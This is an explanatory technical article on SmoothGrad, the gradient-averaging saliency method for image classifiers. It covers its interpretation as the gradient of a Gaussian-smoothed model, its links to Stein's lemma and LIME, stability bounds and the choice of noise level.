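# SmoothGrad: averaging input gradients over noisy copies of an input

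## What SmoothGrad does and why it was proposed

SmoothGrad is a method for finding which parts of an input a machine-learning model responds to. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, computes the gradient of the model's output for each noisy copy, and averages the results. People use it mostly on image classifiers, where the average forms a picture the size of the original image that is brightest where a small change would affect the output most. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *SmoothGrad* (2017) because a picture made from a single gradient tends to look like television static. The method is still in use, and *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) includes it among the methods for explaining neural weather forecasts.

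### Class scores and input gradients

An image classifier computes a number called the class score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The score of class $c$ on an image $x$ is written $S_c(x)$, where $x$ is the list of all the pixel values. This usually means the score before the network's last step, which converts the scores into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, whereas the raw score concerns class $c$ alone.

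The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of one class score with respect to each input value. Three grey pixels are enough to see what it contains. Let brightness run from 0 to 1, and let the score be

$$S(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 4\max(0,\; x_3 - 0.5).$$

For the image $x = (0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0.4)$, the score is 1.4 and the input gradient is $(3, -2, 0)$. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.02, and brightening the third doesn't change it. But the gradient describes the score only very close to $x$. Raising the third pixel from 0.4 to 0.9 more than doubles the score, to 3.0, even though the gradient for that pixel is 0 at $x$.

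One could estimate each derivative of a real network by changing one input value slightly and measuring how the output changes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a pixel whose red value goes from 232 to 233 while the network's confidence in "cat" drops from 96.5 to 96.4 percent. The ratio of the two changes approximates one entry of the gradient. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so estimating the whole gradient this way would take about 150,000 runs of the network. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes every entry in one forward and one backward pass.

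A sensitivity map is the input gradient, or a quantity computed from it, displayed as an image. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight is a natural measure of that pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image it is approximated by a linear function whose weights are the input gradient. To get one brightness per pixel, they took the absolute value of the gradient and kept the largest of the three colour channels. They then turned the maps into object outlines and entered the localisation contest of ILSVRC-2013, an image-recognition competition. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, compared with the winner's 29.9, but their network was trained only on class labels, without boxes marking the objects, so the result shows that the maps carry information about where objects are.

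### Why raw gradients give speckled maps

Plain gradient maps are also hard to read. Smilkov and colleagues printed one for a photograph of a gazelle, and its scattered bright dots match the animal only roughly. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still describes such maps as noisy and cluttered.

Part of the cause is the ReLU units that most image classifiers of the period use. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged, much like the third term of the toy score. The gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, and a deep network has many such points. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that in plain ReLU networks, the correlation between gradients at different inputs halves with each added layer, until the gradient resembles white noise. But they analyzed untrained networks and expected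 training to reduce the effect.

Pooling also adds a pattern to the gradients. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small patch, so the gradient passes back only to that value's position. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found a checkerboard in the gradients of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, just after max-pooling. The pattern weakened when they substituted average-pooling. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, which suggests that some of the noise in the gradients comes from the architecture rather than from what the network learned.

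*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) attributes the noise to features that are irrelevant to the class but still pass through the network. Kim and colleagues pasted a 10-by-10 square of random pixels over the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and trained a network on the result. The square could not help distinguish the classes, yet its pixels still received nonzero gradients. Their conclusion that sensitivity maps can be untruthful seems too strong, because a nonzero gradient means that the score does change when the pixel changes, and a network may well respond to pixels that are useless to it. The experiment does show that a bright dot in a map need not mark anything that helps the classification.

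It is also possible that the speckle is accurate and that pixels scattered across the image are central to the decision. Smilkov and colleagues listed this first among their hypotheses. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) lean towards it in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, where they trace the speckle to ReLU networks' reliance on very fine detail.

### The procedure

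SmoothGrad leaves the network alone and changes only where one takes the gradient.

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise, and a sample count $n$, the number of noisy copies.
2. Make $n$ copies of the input, and add to every value in every copy an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Compute the input gradient of the same class score at each copy.
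4. Average the $n$ gradients, entry by entry, and display the result as a sensitivity map.

As a formula:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\nabla S_c$ is the input gradient and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise added to the $i$-th copy. SmoothGrad needs $n$ forward and backward passes, while the plain gradient needs one. Smilkov and colleagues chose the noise level and the number of copies by eye, settling on noise of 10 to 20 percent of the input's range and about 50 copies.

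In the three-pixel example with $\sigma = 0.1$ and four copies, the noise on the third pixel might be −0.05, 0.12, 0.03 and −0.14, which makes its brightness 0.35, 0.52, 0.43 and 0.26. Only the second copy is past the kink at 0.5, so the four derivatives are 0, 4, 0 and 0, and their average is 1. With very many copies the average approaches about 0.63, because the noise moves the pixel past the kink about 16 percent of the time. The entries for the other two pixels stay at 3 and −2, since the score is linear in them. SmoothGrad therefore gives some weight to a pixel whose raw gradient is 0, but that weight, 0.63, is not the slope of the score at any point, since the slope for that pixel is always either 0 or 4.

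SmoothGrad's formula averages signed gradients, and any absolute value comes afterwards, at the display stage. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a version that averages maps already made positive and rescaled. The results can differ a great deal. If a pixel's derivative is +5 in one noisy copy and −5 in another, the average is 0 under the formula but 5 if the absolute value comes first. Squaring the gradients before averaging, or taking their variance, also discards the sign and measures something different from either version.

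### What Smilkov and colleagues tried

The 2017 experiments used Inception v3, a large classifier trained on the ILSVRC-2013 photographs, and a small convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Smilkov and colleagues motivated SmoothGrad with a plot of the derivatives for a single pixel. They took one image and gradually added one random noise pattern with a standard deviation of 0.01. The clean and fully noised images look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. But the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values swung widely, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient. They argued that if the derivative is that unstable, its average over a neighbourhood should be more meaningful than its value at one point. The plot covers only one pixel of one image in one noise direction, so it shows that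 such swings happen but not how common they are.

A good part of the paper is about display choices, which can change how a map looks and so make it harder to judge maps by appearance. On photographs, taking the absolute value of the gradients gave clearer maps, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. On MNIST, where the digits are always white, keeping the sign was useful. A few pixels have gradients so large that the rest of the map can come out almost black unless the values are capped, and Smilkov and colleagues found that capping them at the 99th percentile was enough. Some methods also multiply the map by the image. This makes the map sharper, but part of that sharpness may come from the image itself, and if black has the value 0, a black ball can never be highlighted.

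For their main comparison, Smilkov and colleagues looked through a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad against the raw gradient and two established methods. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image, often a black one, to the input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Guided Backprop discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the ReLU units. They found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of Integrated Gradients and the raw gradient, meaning that the highlights fell on the object and left the background dark. Guided Backprop gave the sharpest maps when it worked, but it tended to fail on images with a uniform background. SmoothGrad helped most on those same images, though the researchers could only guess why.

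"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" also compares methods on photographs containing two objects, such as a cat and a dog. For each method, it computes a map for each class, rescales both maps to run from 0 to 1, and subtracts one from the other. A method that separates the classes should show the cat in one colour and the dog in the other. In the images shown, SmoothGrad separated the two best by eye and Guided Backprop worst.

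The last experiment also added noise to the training data, an old technique for making networks generalise better. This too made the maps cleaner on both networks, and the two effects seemed to add up. Of the four combinations, training with noise and then applying SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps. However, a network trained on noisy images is a different network. Its cleaner maps may accurately describe a smoother function, in which case they would be of little use for understanding the network it replaced.

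Smilkov and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad quantitatively, because no ground truth exists for what a sensitivity map should look like. They wrote that one cannot tell in advance whether the speckle in these maps reflects how the network classifies or has a more superficial cause. They conjectured that it comes from fluctuating derivatives, but also suggested that random noise might affect some textures more than others. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies SmoothGrad to its own maps and still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model.

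### Faithfulness and visual clarity

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Visual clarity is how coherent a map looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make nearly the same distinction for language models, between faithfulness and what they call plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people.

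A gradient map can be accurate but unreadable. If a linear classifier's weights are +1 and −1 arranged randomly over the image, its input gradient equals those weights for every input. The map then shows exactly how the score responds to each pixel, but it looks like static because the weights are arranged randomly.

A map can look sharp and yet depend little on what the network has learned. Guided Backprop gave the sharpest pictures in the 2017 comparison, but when Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of several networks with random ones, its maps hardly changed. They also ran an ordinary edge detector, which involves no classifier, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps.

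Looking at 200 images therefore tests the maps' visual clarity, not their faithfulness to the network. People may judge a map faithful because it highlights the gazelle, where they would look themselves, which Mucsányi and colleagues call confirmation bias. If the network recognised the gazelle by the grass behind it, a faithful map would highlight the grass and look wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who could already tell how the model reasons would not need the explanation.

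Showing that an explanation helps people in their work doesn't settle the matter either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when it highlights punctuation, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

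Faithfulness is difficult to measure directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats this as an open problem. Researchers rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. A claim of faithfulness must also specify what the explanation is faithful to. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method builds in its own definition of importance. For example, both values for the third pixel of the toy image are exactly right, since 0 is the slope of the score at $x$ and 0.63 is the average slope around $x$ at that noise level.

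## The average as the gradient of a Gaussian-smoothed model

The value of 0.63 that SmoothGrad gave the third pixel of the toy image is exactly the slope, with respect to that pixel, of the function that returns the average score over noisy copies of an image. The same holds for any ReLU network, so a SmoothGrad map is the plain gradient map of a second model that is smoother than the trained network.

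### Swapping the gradient and the average

Let $S$ be one class score. The Gaussian-smoothed model is

$$S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[S(x+\varepsilon)], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible draws of the noise. Its gradient is

$$\nabla S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\nabla S(x+\varepsilon)].$$

SmoothGrad's average approaches the right-hand side as the sample count grows. Smilkov and colleagues described their method as smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian kernel. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues proved in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) that smoothing the score first and then taking its gradient gives the same result.

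The derivation is short. Move pixel $i$ by a small step $h$, and write $e_i$ for the image that is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere. Both noisy averages can use the same noise, so

$$\frac{S_\sigma(x+he_i)-S_\sigma(x)}{h} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S(x+\varepsilon+he_i)-S(x+\varepsilon)}{h}\right].$$

As $h$ shrinks to zero, the left side becomes the partial derivative of the smoothed model, and the fraction on the right becomes the partial derivative of the original score at a noisy copy. Taking the limit inside the average is justified if the score never changes by more than some fixed number $M$ times the distance the input moves, because the fraction then always lies between $-M$ and $M$. The class scores of a ReLU network meet this condition because they consist of finitely many linear pieces, and $M$ can be the steepest slope among them. The gradient doesn't exist at the kinks between pieces,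 but the kinks have zero volume, so a noisy copy lands on one with probability zero.

The identity can fail when the function has jumps. For example, the predicted label, unlike the score, is 1 if the network picks the class and 0 otherwise. This function is flat almost everywhere, so the average of its gradients is 0. But its smoothed version is the fraction of noisy copies that the network assigns to the class, which changes gradually as the image approaches the boundary. A decision tree has the same problem because its output is a set of flat steps.

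The identity also holds only for the average of signed gradients. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with an absolute value inside the average, and note that the result is then not the gradient of the smoothed model.

This kind of averaging is a convolution, and in two dimensions it is the Gaussian blur used in photo editors. SmoothGrad instead blurs the score as a function of the whole image, in a space with one dimension for every pixel value, so it doesn't blur the map or mix a pixel's derivative with those of its neighbours. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, and the same argument applies to the uniform noise that Wang and colleagues also tried.

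*AdaptGrad* (2024) treats SmoothGrad as a Monte Carlo method, in which the noise level $\sigma$ alone determines the value that the average converges to, and the sample count determines only how close the average comes to that value. Smilkov and colleagues observed that their maps became smoother as they averaged more copies. Under this interpretation, the maps became smoother because the Monte Carlo error shrank, while the smoothed model stayed the same.

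### Two functions worked through

A single ReLU, $\max(0, u)$, has slope 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. With noise added to $u$, the average slope is simply the probability that the noisy value is positive, which is $\Phi(u/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The smoothed function works out as

$$u\,\Phi(u/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(u/\sigma),$$

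with $\varphi$ the normal density, and differentiating it does return $\Phi(u/\sigma)$. For the toy image the third pixel sits one standard deviation below its kink, so its smoothed slope is $4\,\Phi(-1) \approx 0.63$.

A network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of ReLUs, $S(x) = \sum_j a_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x + b_j)$, and its SmoothGrad map has an exact formula:

$$\nabla S_\sigma(x) = \sum_j a_j\, w_j\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_j\cdot x + b_j}{\sigma \lVert w_j\rVert}\right).$$

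The raw gradient includes a unit's weights in full if the unit is on and omits them if it is off. SmoothGrad scales each unit's contribution by the fraction of noisy copies for which the unit is on. Wang and colleagues build on a related result by Dombrowski and colleagues, who replaced the ReLUs of a one-hidden-layer network with Softplus units, whose slope changes gradually. The plain gradient of the altered network closely approximated SmoothGrad on the original. Deeper networks have no such simple formula, because the noise is no longer Gaussian when it reaches the later layers.

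As $\sigma$ shrinks, $\Phi(u/\sigma)$ approaches the raw slope of 0 or 1, except exactly at the kink, where it stays at one half however small the noise. The smoothed score, unlike its slope, converges to the original uniformly, meaning that the largest gap between the two scores over all inputs shrinks to zero. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes this convergence and calls Gaussian smoothing the standard remedy for networks with kinks.

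Kinks are not needed for the two slopes to disagree. Consider

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x),$$

a straight line with a fine ripple on it. The ripple never moves the value by more than 0.1, but it dominates the slope, which is $1 + 10\cos(100x)$ and therefore 11 at $x = 0$. Gaussian averaging multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$, so the smoothed slope at 0 is

$$1 + 10\,e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}.$$

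| Noise level $\sigma$ | Slope of the smoothed function at 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 11 |
| 0.01 | 7.07 |
| 0.02 | 2.35 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 |

The raw gradient is the better guide here when the input moves a short distance, and the smoothed gradient is better when it moves further. Moving $x$ from 0 to 0.01 raises $f$ by 0.094, an average slope of 9.4, which is fairly close to the raw gradient. Moving it from 0 to 0.5 raises $f$ by 0.47, an average slope of about 0.95, which is much closer to the smoothed value of 1. Averaging the absolute slopes at $\sigma = 0.05$ would give about 6.4 instead of 1.

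### Average logits and average probabilities

The smoothed model depends on which output one differentiates. SmoothGrad normally uses the raw class score, or logit, and so explains the average logit. The average logit and the average probability can favour different classes. Suppose there are two classes, and that B always has a logit of 0, while A has a logit of 10 on a fifth of the noisy copies and −1 on the rest. A's average logit is 1.2, which is higher than B's. But A's average probability is only about 0.42, compared with 0.58 for B, because a logit of 10 can't push a probability above 1.

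Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, altered photographs step by step until a smoothed network assigned them to a chosen class. Each step required the smoothed network's gradient. For the average logit, they estimated it by averaging the logit gradients over 20 noisy copies. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average even with few copies. The usual training objective uses the log of the average probability, and they knew of no unbiased estimator for its gradient. They tried both, using a biased estimate for the second, and the average logit gave images that looked more like the chosen class.

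The bias matters little for a sensitivity map. The gradient of $\log \bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability, equals the gradient of $\bar p$ divided by $\bar p$. Dividing by a single number changes the brightness of the whole map but not its pattern, so averaging the gradients of the probability gives the right pattern. Averaging logit gradients gives a different one. A standard SmoothGrad map therefore may not explain the classifiers used in randomized smoothing, which typically average probabilities or predicted labels.

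### Stein's lemma and the covariance form

There is a second way to compute the gradient of the smoothed model, and it needs no gradients of the network. Write the average as an integral over noisy images $z$:

$$S_\sigma(x) = \int S(z)\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)\,dz,$$

where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of the noise. The image $x$ now appears only in the density. Differentiating the density with respect to $x$ multiplies it by $(z-x)/\sigma^2$, and $z-x$ is the noise, so

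$$\nabla S_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\varepsilon\, S(x+\varepsilon)].$$

Setting this equal to the average gradient gives Stein's lemma, $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\,S(x+\varepsilon)] = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla S(x+\varepsilon)]$. Because the noise has mean zero, entry $i$ of the left side is the covariance between the noise on pixel $i$ and the score. A pixel is therefore bright in a SmoothGrad map if the score tends to move with the noise on that pixel. For a ReLU at its kink, $\varepsilon \max(0,\varepsilon)$ averages to $\sigma^2/2$, and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives a slope of one half, as before.

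The covariance form also works for functions with jumps. For a step from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$, it gives a slope of $0.399/\sigma$ at the step, which is the true slope of the smoothed step, while the average gradient is 0. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) states Stein's lemma for any function whose derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. A step function meets both conditions but violates the lemma, so the statement must also rule out jumps. This gap is small because ordinary network scores have no jumps, and the paper's results based on the lemma still hold for them.

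Smoothing also removes the model's kinks. Differentiating the integral above only requires differentiating the Gaussian density, which has derivatives of every order, so the smoothed score of a ReLU network has them too.

### The best straight-line fit to noisy samples

The covariance divided by the variance is the slope of a regression line, and Agarwal and colleagues used this to connect SmoothGrad to LIME, a widely used explanation method. LIME perturbs an input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. Agarwal and colleagues defined a variant for continuous inputs, C-LIME, which uses Gaussian noise and fits a linear function by ordinary least squares. They proved that with unlimited samples, C-LIME and SmoothGrad return the same explanation.

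To see why, look for the intercept $b$ and weights $w$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(S(x+\varepsilon) - b - w\cdot\varepsilon\big)^2\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb{E}[S(x+\varepsilon)]$, the smoothed score at $x$. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\,S(x+\varepsilon)] = \sigma^2 w$, because the noise values on different pixels are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$. Hence

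$$w = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\varepsilon\,S(x+\varepsilon)] = \nabla S_\sigma(x).$$

The theorem also covers correlated noise, with the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix replacing $1/\sigma^2$. If C-LIME adds the usual squared penalty on the weights, with strength $\lambda$, then under independent noise every weight is multiplied by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, so the map looks the same.

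Agarwal and colleagues checked the match on small neural networks trained on simulated points, the finances of Polish companies and records of online shopping sessions. The average distance between the two explanations fell with more samples and was already small at about 100. These inputs had 2 to 15 features. For photographs, the two methods would give very different explanations at any practical sample count. If the score is exactly linear, SmoothGrad gets every weight right from one noisy copy, while least squares needs at least as many copies as there are unknowns, which is about 150,000 for a photograph. The match also doesn't extend to standard LIME, because it first divides continuous features into bins.

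The best straight line can still fit the function poorly. For the rippled line at $x = 0$, the best straight line accounts for 89 percent of the variance in the function's value across noisy copies when $\sigma = 0.01$, only a third when $\sigma = 0.05$, and 98 percent when $\sigma = 0.5$, where the ripple is tiny compared with the overall rise. SmoothGrad returns the slope but not how well the line fits, which one could compute from the scores of the same noisy copies with little extra work.

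Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, generalised the idea. In their framework an explanation is a simple model that approximates the complex one near an input, and one specifies it by choosing the class of simple models, the distribution of perturbations and the loss to minimise. They showed that eight popular methods fit this description. SmoothGrad uses linear models, additive Gaussian noise and a loss they call gradient matching:

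$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla S(x+\varepsilon) - w \rVert^2.$$

C-LIME uses the same noise with squared error on the outputs. Integrated Gradients also uses gradient matching, but it multiplies the input by a random number between 0 and 1 instead of adding noise.

The gradient-matching result holds exactly for any set of noisy copies, but it is not very informative by itself, because the mean of any set of vectors minimises the average squared distance to them. The squared-error result is more informative because it relates the map to the scores the network produces.

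Han and colleagues also proved a "no-free-lunch" theorem. Suppose we choose the model from the simple class whose largest error over all inputs is smallest. However well an explanation fits the original model in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where the explanation's largest error is at least as large as that of the chosen model over all inputs. The proof constructs this neighbourhood to include the input where the explanation's error is largest, so the theorem doesn't show that the explanation fails in any particular nearby region. The rippled line shows that the best explanation can change even over a short distance, since the best slope is 7.07 in one neighbourhood and 1 in another five times as wide.

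In their experiments, they used a small network that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They disturbed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. If a ranking is good, the prediction should barely change. SmoothGrad and the raw gradient did best when the features were disturbed with Gaussian noise. When features were set to zero, the best results came from Integrated Gradients, LIME and the other methods built on scaling or switching off features. Methods thus score better on faithfulness tests that use their own kind of perturbation, and a good score for SmoothGrad under Gaussian noise is close to what the mathematics guarantees.

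### How fast the map can change

The smoothed model's gradient is continuous, even though a ReLU network's raw gradient jumps at every kink. Agarwal and colleagues measured the smoothed gradient's stability by its Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ such that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the input moves. They argued that if the raw gradient never exceeds $M$ in length, then $L$ is at most $M/(2\sigma)$.

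The dependence on $\sigma$ is right, but the constant is too small. For $f(x) = |x|$, the slope is −1 or +1, so $M = 1$. The smoothed slope is $2\Phi(x/\sigma) - 1$, and at 0 it changes at a rate of $2\varphi(0)/\sigma \approx 0.798/\sigma$, which exceeds the bound of $0.5/\sigma$. The error comes from a lemma comparing the noise distributions around two inputs, where Agarwal and colleagues equate the integral of the absolute difference between two densities with the total variation distance, which is half as large. Correcting this doubles their bound to $M/\sigma$.

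A direct argument gives the best possible constant. Applying the covariance form to the gradient itself, the rate at which the map changes as the input moves in a direction $u$ of unit length is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[(u\cdot\varepsilon)\,\nabla S(x+\varepsilon)].$$

The gradient is at most $M$ long, and $|u\cdot\varepsilon|$ averages $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so

$$L \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{M}{\sigma} \approx 0.798\,\frac{M}{\sigma}.$$

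The function $|x|$ reaches this bound, so no smaller constant works for signed gradients. A single ReLU would not have revealed the error, because its slope runs only from 0 to 1 and its smoothed slope changes at a rate of at most $0.399/\sigma$, which is within the published bound.

Doubling the noise level therefore halves the bound, whatever the number of pixels. Wang and colleagues proved a similar result for models whose output, rather than gradient, is bounded. If the output always lies between $-F$ and $F$, the Lipschitz constant of the map is at most $2F/\sigma^2$. A more careful calculation reduces the 2 to about 0.97. This bound suits probabilities, for which $F = 1$. The logits of a ReLU network usually have no upper limit when noise can move the input arbitrarily far, so they require the bound based on $M$. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) uses Stein's lemma to derive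 another $1/\sigma$ bound, on how much the map can change when the network's weights change.

These bounds are hard to evaluate for a real network because computing $M$ exactly for a deep network is intractable. They also apply only to the exact average, which SmoothGrad estimates from $n$ samples. If the same noise patterns are reused for every input, the SmoothGrad map of a ReLU network still jumps when a noisy copy crosses a kink, but each jump is $1/n$ the size of the jump in that copy's gradient. If the noise is redrawn for every input, Monte Carlo error makes the maps differ even when the inputs are identical. This error probably explains why Agarwal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad became stable with fewer samples at lower noise levels, even though the bound gets worse as the noise level falls. Monte Carlo error dominates at small sample counts, and it tends to be smaller when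 the noisy copies lie close together.

The stability is still visible in practice. Wang and colleagues attacked explanations by searching for small changes to an image that would alter the map but not the predicted class. They used 500 images from each of two smaller datasets and 1,000 from ImageNet, the source of the ILSVRC photographs. SmoothGrad and its uniform-noise variant held up better than the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients on most of their measures. However, a stable method isn't necessarily faithful, since one that returned a blank map for every image would have a Lipschitz constant of zero.

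### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. They wrote that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". Their argument expands the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around $x$ and then averages. For a function of one variable with slope $g$, the odd powers of the noise average to zero, which leaves

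$$\mathbb{E}\,[g(x+\varepsilon)] = g(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,g''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\,g''''(x) + \cdots$$

Seo and colleagues looked in this series for a term that would represent smoothing. They found only the raw gradient and a sum of higher derivatives, so they concluded that SmoothGrad is not a form of smoothing.

The higher-derivative terms produce the smoothing. The first correction lowers the value at a peak of $g$, where the second derivative is negative, and raises it at a trough. The series is the Taylor expansion of Gaussian convolution. For the rippled line at $x = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, its successive sums are 11, 6, 7.25, 7.04 and 7.07, which approach the smoothed slope found above.

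A more serious problem is that the expansion requires the score to have several continuous derivatives, but it is meant to describe ReLU networks, whose logits are linear between kinks. Their second and higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the series gives the raw gradient at every noise level. For a single ReLU at $x = 0.1$ with $\sigma = 1$, it gives a slope of 1. The true average is $\Phi(0.1) \approx 0.54$, because the noise moves 46 percent of the copies below zero, where the slope is 0. The series leaves this out because derivatives at $x$ don't depend on a kink elsewhere. Seo and colleagues applied a function such as softmax to the scores, which adds some curvature between the kinks, but the series still doesn't account for the kinks.

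They acknowledged in a footnote that most networks are only piecewise differentiable, but argued that networks can approximate any smooth function. This doesn't justify the expansion, because two functions can be close in value and have very different slopes, as the rippled line and the plain line $y = x$ do. The objection is weaker for many recent image models, which use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. Their derivatives exist, so the series can describe the effect of a little noise, though it may not converge when the noise is large.

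Seo and colleagues are right in one sense. SmoothGrad does not change the network, so the network's own gradient remains as rough as it was before the averaging.

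## Choosing the noise level and the number of samples

The noise level $\sigma$ determines which smoothed model a SmoothGrad map explains. The sample count $n$ affects only how accurately the map explains that model, so more computation can make up for too few samples but can't determine which $\sigma$ to use.

### Units for the noise level

Smilkov and colleagues expressed the noise level as $\sigma/(x_{\max}-x_{\min})$, the standard deviation divided by the range of the input values. Noise of 15 percent thus has a standard deviation of 0.15 if the pixels run from 0 to 1, and about 38 if they run from 0 to 255. Dividing by the range matters because networks often receive rescaled pixels. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced AdaptGrad, gives the range of preprocessed ImageNet pixels as −2.12 to 2.64,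 a width of 4.76. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 is added after this preprocessing, the noise level is only about 3 percent.

This can make published settings hard to compare. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* specifies 50 copies and noise at 10 percent of the normalized pixel range. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used 20 copies and $\sigma = 0.1$ on game-playing agents, but gave no range. Variance and standard deviation are also easy to mix up. Zhou and colleagues call $\sigma$ the variance of the noise, although their formulas use it as the standard deviation. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise with a variance of 0.15 would have a standard deviation of 39 percent of the range.

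### Too little noise and too much

The usual advice to set the noise level at 10 to 20 percent is based on a figure in the 2017 paper, which shows maps for five photographs of gazelles at several noise levels, each averaged over 50 noisy copies. At 10 to 20 percent, the maps lost much of their speckle but kept the structure of the image. Smilkov and colleagues suggested this range for one network, Inception, and said the best level depends on the input.

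With very little noise, SmoothGrad just returns the raw gradient. With a great deal, the map stops depending on the image. In the one-hidden-layer formula of the previous section, the fraction of noisy copies for which a unit is on approaches one half for every unit as $\sigma$ grows, so the map approaches

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j a_j w_j,$$

which does not contain $x$. Deeper ReLU networks also have a limit that is the same for every image, because far from the origin the direction of the noise alone decides which linear piece a copy falls on. A map made with too much noise can therefore look clean and still have little to do with the photograph.

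Even the recommended noise levels move an image far from the original. The noise changes each of $d$ values independently, so its squared length averages $d\sigma^2$ and its length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$ values. If these values range from 0 to 1, 15 percent noise has a length of about $0.15 \times 388 \approx 58$. The length hardly varies between copies (its standard deviation is about 0.1), so every copy is about this far from the original.

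| Noise level | Distance moved (224 by 224, colour) | Values pushed out of range |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 19 | 4% |
| 10% | 39 | 8% |
| 15% | 58 | 12% |
| 20% | 78 | 16% |

The last column assumes that pixel values are spread evenly over the range.

Random noise that moves the input a distance of 58 affects the score less than that distance suggests, because the noise spreads over all directions. If the score were linear with weights of total length $L$, noise of 15 percent would typically change it by $0.15L$, whereas a step of length 58 in the direction of the weights would change it by $58L$. A network can therefore tolerate much more random noise than deliberately chosen noise. One has to measure whether it tolerates 15 percent. The correct classifications that Smilkov and colleagues reported were for noise at least ten times weaker than they recommended for the maps.

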